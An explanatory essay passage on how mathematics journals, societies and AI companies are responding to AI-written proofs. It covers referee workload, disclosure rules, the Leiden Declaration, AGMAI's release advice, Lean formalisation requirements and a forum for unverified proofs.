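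Craven and Achim both predict that experts will spend less time refereeing. Craven expects them to withdraw because other authors do not do their share, and Achim because an hour of reading achieves less. If Craven is right, a journal could keep more of its referees by limiting each author's submissions, as arXiv does, or by asking for reviews in return. In Achim's model, neither measure would help unless it also gave the editor more information about the quality of the papers.

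### A market in correct theorems

Journals also receive papers that their named authors bought from paper mills. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, cites an estimate that such papers make up at least 2 percent of submissions across the sciences, and warns that a mill might one day sell true theorems.

Eric Dolores-Cuenca, a postdoc at Yonsei University in South Korea, imagines a company that trains one program to recognise important mathematical questions and has another try to answer them. A third could formalise the proofs and discard those that fail. Even if the second program answered only 1 percent of 10,000 questions, the company would have 100 papers to sell, as many as the journal in the earlier example can referee in a year.

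He presents this as a possibility, not something he has found. But some of the experts he asked at two conferences in 2026 thought it plausible within a few years and could not think of a way for journals to detect it. Some said their students were already working on programs to predict which problems are important.

Refereeing might not catch these papers, because referees look for errors and there might be none. Software that detects AI writing would not help either, because a buyer could rewrite the text. Journals could ask authors to explain their work in a talk, but Dolores-Cuenca notes that an honest speaker may also do badly because of nerves, inexperience or a language barrier. *Bernoulli*'s requirement that authors fully understand their papers would forbid the practice, but the journal has no obvious way to check whether they do.

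The literature would gain true theorems, so the main harm would be to other mathematicians. A buyer could win a job or a grant over someone who had spent two years on a single proof. Readers with questions about the proof would also have nobody to ask, since the buyer named as its author couldn't answer them.

One reader replied to Dolores-Cuenca that journals may eventually publish only a tiny share of results, those that deserve a wide audience, and that universities will have to judge researchers some other way. That would make a bought paper less valuable, but only once hiring committees had stopped counting publications.

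### Whether AI checks will lighten the load

AI checks could save referees a lot of time, and some referees already insist on them. Michael Goldman, a research director at the French national research agency CNRS, trusts an AI model's check of a proof more than a human's, including his own. He says he will no longer spend hours tediously checking papers, particularly for journals that forbid him to use a model. A journal that bans AI checks may therefore lose referees as well as the time savings.

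Suppose that checking takes 6 of the 7.5 hours a referee spends on a 30-page paper, and that a model does all the checking. The referee then needs only 1.5 hours per paper, so the journal's 750 hours are enough for 500 papers instead of 100, far more than it would need if submissions doubled. But Craven thinks arXiv's mathematics submissions could more than double between January 2026 and January 2027, and if the journal's submissions doubled every year, they would exceed 500 in the third year.

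The saving is also likely to be smaller than this. Models still miss errors and raise false alarms, and *Bernoulli* requires referees to critically evaluate an AI tool's output. If the tool flags a step on page 90, the referee may have to understand much of the proof to decide whether the step is wrong.

The remaining hours of refereeing go to questions that checking the proof with a model does not settle. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026), Charles-Albert Lehalle, an applied mathematician at École Polytechnique, recalls that in 2018 André Joyal looked forward to proof assistants that would leave referees to decide only whether a result is interesting. Lehalle thinks this was always most of the job. When he published two of his own papers, the discussion was about whether to split one in half and which branch of mathematics to use for the other, and nobody questioned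 the proofs.

Achim's model supports the use of better checking tools, including formal proofs. If a given review takes less time, the editor is at least as well off and referees give at least as many hours as before. Reliable information about a paper before review also helps. A Lean certificate might provide both. Unknown authors would gain the most, because an editor who had confirmed the formal statement would not have to guess from the author's name whether the theorem was true. A certificate would not expose a paper mill that sold correct theorems.

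AI checks could also change how often authors submit papers. Achim cites work by Bergstrom and Gross on a vicious circle in which extra submissions make reviews less accurate, which encourages more people to submit. Liu and Tan have studied how more precise reviewing can interrupt this cycle. If AI checks made journals' decisions more accurate, authors would have less reason to submit weak papers, but if the checks only made decisions faster, authors could submit those papers to more journals in the same year.

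## Proposed rules for AI-written proofs

*Bernoulli* now requires authors to understand the papers they submit, but its editors mostly have to take an author's word for it. Between June and October 2026, mathematicians proposed many other rules for AI-written proofs, from a note naming the model to a complete proof in Lean. Most of these rules would not stop a non-specialist from submitting a false 150-page proof. Requiring a Lean proof, or an author who can explain the argument to experts, probably would, but those two rules would also be the hardest for an amateur with a correct proof to satisfy.

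### The Leiden Declaration

About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at Leiden University in September 2025 to discuss the mechanisation of mathematical research. A working group of sixteen then spent eight months drafting recommendations, which Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) published on 2 June as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it and the European Mathematical Society (EMS, 2026) welcomed it. By the end of August more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

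Under the declaration, responsibility for a proof's correctness and citations "remains exclusively with the human authors", however much of it a model wrote. Authors should disclose the tools they used, look for the earlier work that made the result possible, and provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". Societies could go further and require a human description of the central arguments, formal verification, or an outside review before submission. Alper and colleagues also want results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed journals, because press releases and blog posts cannot replace review.

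The advice on credit might have prevented the dispute over OpenAI's August results, in which critics traced key steps to earlier papers. The rule on responsibility is weaker protection against false proofs, because a non-specialist can sincerely accept responsibility for 150 pages without being able to find an error in them. Journals also held authors responsible long before AI. Authors decide whether a formal proof is feasible, and someone who has never used Lean could honestly decide that it isn't. The measures for societies would do more, but only if journals adopt them, and an endorsement from the International Mathematical Union does not oblige journals to do so.

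### Disclosure and its limits

Editors have begun to adopt rules on disclosing AI use. arXiv and *Bernoulli* both have one, although *Bernoulli*'s is too recent for anyone to know its effect. The clearest evidence of how such a rule works comes from SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes reviewing for it in *On AI Disclosures* (2026). He received 42 papers and judged at least 12 to be low-quality and heavily AI-written.

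The conference had about 50 percent more submissions than it expected. If all the extra papers had been of this kind, they would have made up a third of the total, close to the 29 percent in Kretschmer's pile. One reviewer's pile is a small sample, but it fits his suspicion that AI-written papers caused the increase.

SODA required authors to disclose their use of AI. Kretschmer calls the rule "effectively useless" because it was vague and had too many loopholes. Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and few of those who followed it gave enough detail to help a reviewer. One team admitted in its response to reviews that a model had written the whole paper and that they had never read it. They were testing whether such papers could get past referees. Another paper received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening and did not notice that the later proofs had no substance.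 SODA requires reviewers to read only the abstract, the references and the first ten pages, so they could skip about 140 pages of a 150-page proof.

Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosures. The disclosure on his own essay names GPT-5.6 Sol, lists the tasks he gave it, such as searching for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and states that he wrote all the text himself. For a long proof, the most useful detail is probably who has checked which parts. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) ask authors to indicate where humans verified the work. If a non-specialist truthfully disclosed that nobody had read past page 20, an editor could quickly return the paper.

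An obvious objection to requiring authors to disclose AI help is that nobody can verify what they report. Acuaviva and Acuaviva, who used AI models to prove five theorems about infinite-dimensional spaces, add that the rule may put people who obey it at a disadvantage. Suppose a hiring committee gives 10 points for a theorem its author proved alone and 6 for one proved with disclosed AI help, and catches 5 percent of authors who hide such help. Someone who hides it can expect 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points, minus 5 percent of the penalty for being caught. The penalty would have to exceed 70 points, the value of seven unaided theorems, for disclosure to give the higher expected score. If the committee gave 9 points for the disclosed theorem, a penalty of just over 10 would be enough.

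Acuaviva and Acuaviva therefore want mathematicians to judge a verified theorem on its merits, regardless of how it was produced. They would benefit from such a norm, but the calculation supports their view. They also worry that researchers will keep their best ideas away from AI models for fear of losing credit. A smaller penalty for admitting AI use would not make a dishonest author admit that no one has read a proof, but it would give other authors less reason to lie.

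### What OpenAI's advisers asked for

AI companies can disclose more than amateurs can, because they control the model and know how often it failed. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, and they decided to set up an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that members receive no money and may say anything in public except confidential information.

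AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. It published its advice on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The rest of the advice is for companies that do so anyway. A mathematician who fully understands a result should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody fully understands the result, the company has further duties. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts one week later and said it had drawn on this advice.

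| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Released results from an internal model and said such testing was important |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for ten results |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average, equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve and how the company chose them | Gave statistics on the number attempted |
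| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state what remains | Released complete Lean certificates for about 42 percent and promised more |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Fund human understanding, and let existing non-profits choose what to support | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |

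The figure for prompts comes from Leech and colleagues. Ten out of 372 results is less than 3 percent. A week was too short to formalise everything, but OpenAI already had the prompts, so lack of time does not explain why it published so few of them.

The number of attempts is the most informative thing OpenAI disclosed, because it implies a success rate of about 9 percent, counting partial solutions. Leech and colleagues contrast this with the 45 percent rate in an earlier announcement. They also convert the average cost, three hours of ChatGPT Pro, to very roughly $100 to $1,000. This average is less useful because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the 7/8 theorem, so we can infer little from it about the cost of that proof.

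The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's advice and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. AHM is right that OpenAI did not accept the request to stop, but OpenAI also said it was working to release the model. If other researchers could use the model, they could at least test its success rate.

Of AGMAI's requests, formalisation would probably have prevented OpenAI's three withdrawals. Publishing prompts and costs would not have exposed the error, and it would not expose one in a non-specialist's 150-page proof either. The non-specialist could easily save and post the chatbot conversation, which would show how many attempts they made and whether the model was told to keep going until it had a complete proof, but someone would still have to read the proof.

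### Requiring a Lean proof

*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) proposes similar rules for everyone who reports a result from an AI model. Axel Boldt, a mathematician at Metropolitan State University in Minnesota, wrote in August that mathematicians' existing norms did not cover prompts or require formal proofs. He wants authors to name the exact model, publish the prompts and any harness, supply a formal proof, and write an explanation that people can follow.

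Boldt's best example of an informative prompt is the one OpenAI published in July with its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that in any network that stays connected when any one link is removed, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. For a triangle, taking the same loop twice is enough. The two-page prompt had several agents try different approaches while others looked for mistakes, and Boldt thinks many mathematicians could learn from it. OpenAI did not say which version of the model it used. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, but others could run the prompt repeatedly and compare the results, as chemists do with an experiment that involves chance.

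Of the proposed rules, requiring a formal proof is the most likely to stop a false 150-page proof. Fukui found the gap in his magic-square proof only because formalizing it in Lean required him to write down the claim he had skipped. Boldt concedes that a formal statement may not match the theorem in the paper and that proof-checker kernels have had bugs, but he still thinks a formal proof is much more likely to be right than a long, complicated informal one.

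A serious objection is that formalising a proof can take a lot of work. OpenAI formalised its 166-page Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours with its own models, whereas Fukui spent months on sixty pages and did not finish. AGMAI allows companies to release a proof before formalising it if the delay would be unacceptable, as long as they state this clearly. The best reply is that somebody has to do the checking, and it seems fairer to ask the person who generated the proof. Without a formal proof, an unpaid referee has to spend a week or more reading the 150 pages.

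That reply is less convincing in fields that Mathlib covers poorly, because the author may first have to formalise decades of earlier work, as Alpöge and Claude did for the Riemann hypothesis. People also need to read any new definitions. A rule that every proof must be in Lean would therefore favour some fields over others for reasons unrelated to how reliable their papers are.

As a compromise, AGMAI suggests formalising a proof "modulo standard results". If a 150-page proof depends on ten published theorems that are not in Mathlib, the author can list them as assumptions and have Lean check everything else. A referee then has to compare ten statements with their sources and read the main theorem and any new definitions. Lean would not catch errors in the assumptions. For example, it would have accepted the theorem that ChatGPT overstated in First Proof's June round, but the mistake would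 have been in a short list that an expert could check instead of in the middle of the argument.

Boldt does not ask authors to make their Lean files fit Mathlib's conventions, since that takes specialised knowledge. This reduces the work for authors, but the next author in the same field may have to build the same tools again.

### A place for unverified proofs

Authors who can't meet these requirements still need somewhere to post their proofs. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a website where people can post AI-generated proofs for others to examine and correct. Marco Trombetti, a group theorist at the University of Naples, has posted several such proofs himself, as proposed solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. He admits that he has not checked every detail.

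On ProofForum, readers could report a gap, suggest a repair, point out that a result is already known, or vouch for the proof. Trombetti wants the site to record separately who generated a proof, who checked it and who made it understandable. He would give substantial credit to a mathematician who turned fifty pages of a model's output into a clear five-page argument. A public record of failed attempts could also keep people from repeating the same search.

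Acuaviva and Acuaviva would support such a site if it clearly labelled unverified material and recorded corrections. They followed a similar rule in their own paper. Their model found two proofs of a theorem about distances between unit vectors. They checked, edited and printed one, and left the other on the project's website because they had not verified it to the same standard.

ProofForum suits a non-specialist with a 150-page AI-written proof better than any journal, because the author doesn't have to pretend to have checked it. A clear label might also have made people more careful about citing OpenAI's proof of Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals, though a label is easily lost when another paper cites the result.

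The site also has to find experts to read the proofs. Many of the AI-generated proofs on Bloom's Erdős site still have no expert readers. Giving mathematicians credit for checking proofs might help if hiring committees valued it. Otherwise, most of the proofs may stay unverified indefinitely, though they wouldn't take up referees' time.

### From a proof to a theory

According to Tao, finding a proof is the first of five stages. Someone then has to verify it and write it up clearly, and other mathematicians have to digest and accept it. Finally, the result becomes part of the field's standard theory, often in a more general form and with a better proof. AI models speed up the early stages more than the later ones. Tao calls the outcome "proof abundance", whereas journals, prizes and hiring rules were designed for scarcity.

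Suppose models produce 100 proofs a month, and mathematicians can verify 10 of them and write readable accounts of 5. The number of unverified proofs then grows by 90 a month. If Lean allows people to verify all 100, that number stops growing, but 95 verified proofs a month still lack a readable account. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was verified in about a day, but no one has written a readable account of it yet.

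Tao would give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and organising results. He accepts that journals may use AI to filter out papers with inadequate verification, missing citations or incoherent writing, but he thinks they still need human referees.

He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. In his view, a proof that nobody can properly explain is incomplete even if a machine has verified it.

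This rule would block the non-specialist's 150 pages whether or not they were correct, and an expert would spend an hour asking questions instead of a week reading. A journal might let honest authors who explain things poorly aloud answer in writing, although a chatbot could then answer for them. The rule would also have kept Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis out of journals in November, because he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it.

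AGMAI wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible, even if nobody understands them, and then pay for the work of understanding them. This is compatible with Tao's rule if "publish" means publishing in a journal. Alpöge's Lean files could go online immediately, and whoever learned to explain the proof could write the journal article.

### Whether AI-written proofs deserve a higher standard

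Boldt thinks a higher "burden of proof" for AI-written work is fair, though it may look like a double standard because journals do not normally ask human authors for Lean files or a record of how they found a proof. He argues that authors who use AI do much less work, that referees need protection from a flood of quickly made papers, and that the aim of mathematics is human understanding. Another reason for extra scrutiny, according to Scientific American, is that AI models tend to make subtle errors.

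Boldt's first argument is the weakest, because the amount of work behind a proof doesn't determine whether it is right. His second is much stronger, because a proof that an author produces with a model in an afternoon can take a referee a week to check. Referees also already read newcomers' work more closely, and readers have even less reason to trust a proof posted by someone who cannot follow it.

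None of this justifies giving an AI-written theorem less credit once people have verified it. Acuaviva and Acuaviva want a high standard of exposition and checking before a referee sees the paper, and equal treatment of the theorem afterwards.

A journal could accept a proof if either its author can explain it or others have confirmed a Lean certificate for it. A non-specialist could then submit a verified proof without understanding it, provided that someone competent had checked the formal statement, though the journal would still have to find a person to explain it. This would be more sensible than requiring a Lean proof from everyone. A universal requirement would avoid singling out AI and remove the need to detect undisclosed AI use, but it would have kept Wiles's repaired proof of Fermat's last theorem out of journals for about thirty years. Mathematicians accepted that proof in the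 1990s, and a complete Lean version did not exist until 2026.

### Keeping a way in for outsiders

Alper and colleagues ask mathematicians to welcome people from other disciplines, make the field's standards explicit and "create pathways for meaningful participation". Some of the proposed rules would make it harder for outsiders to participate. Giving the talk Tao proposes requires years of training or a co-author who has it. A Lean proof requires money and patience, but the kernel checks everyone's proofs by the same rules. Disclosure does little harm to an honest outsider, unless editors use it as a reason to reject the paper unread.

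Liam Price could not have given an expert-level talk on Erdős problem 1196 when GPT-5.4 Pro returned its proof. Lichtman and Tao, who became two of his co-authors, could have given one, and they had only a short argument to read. Someone with a 150-page AI-written proof on an obscure question would have to ask a potential co-author to spend at least a week reading it before either of them knew whether there was anything to publish.
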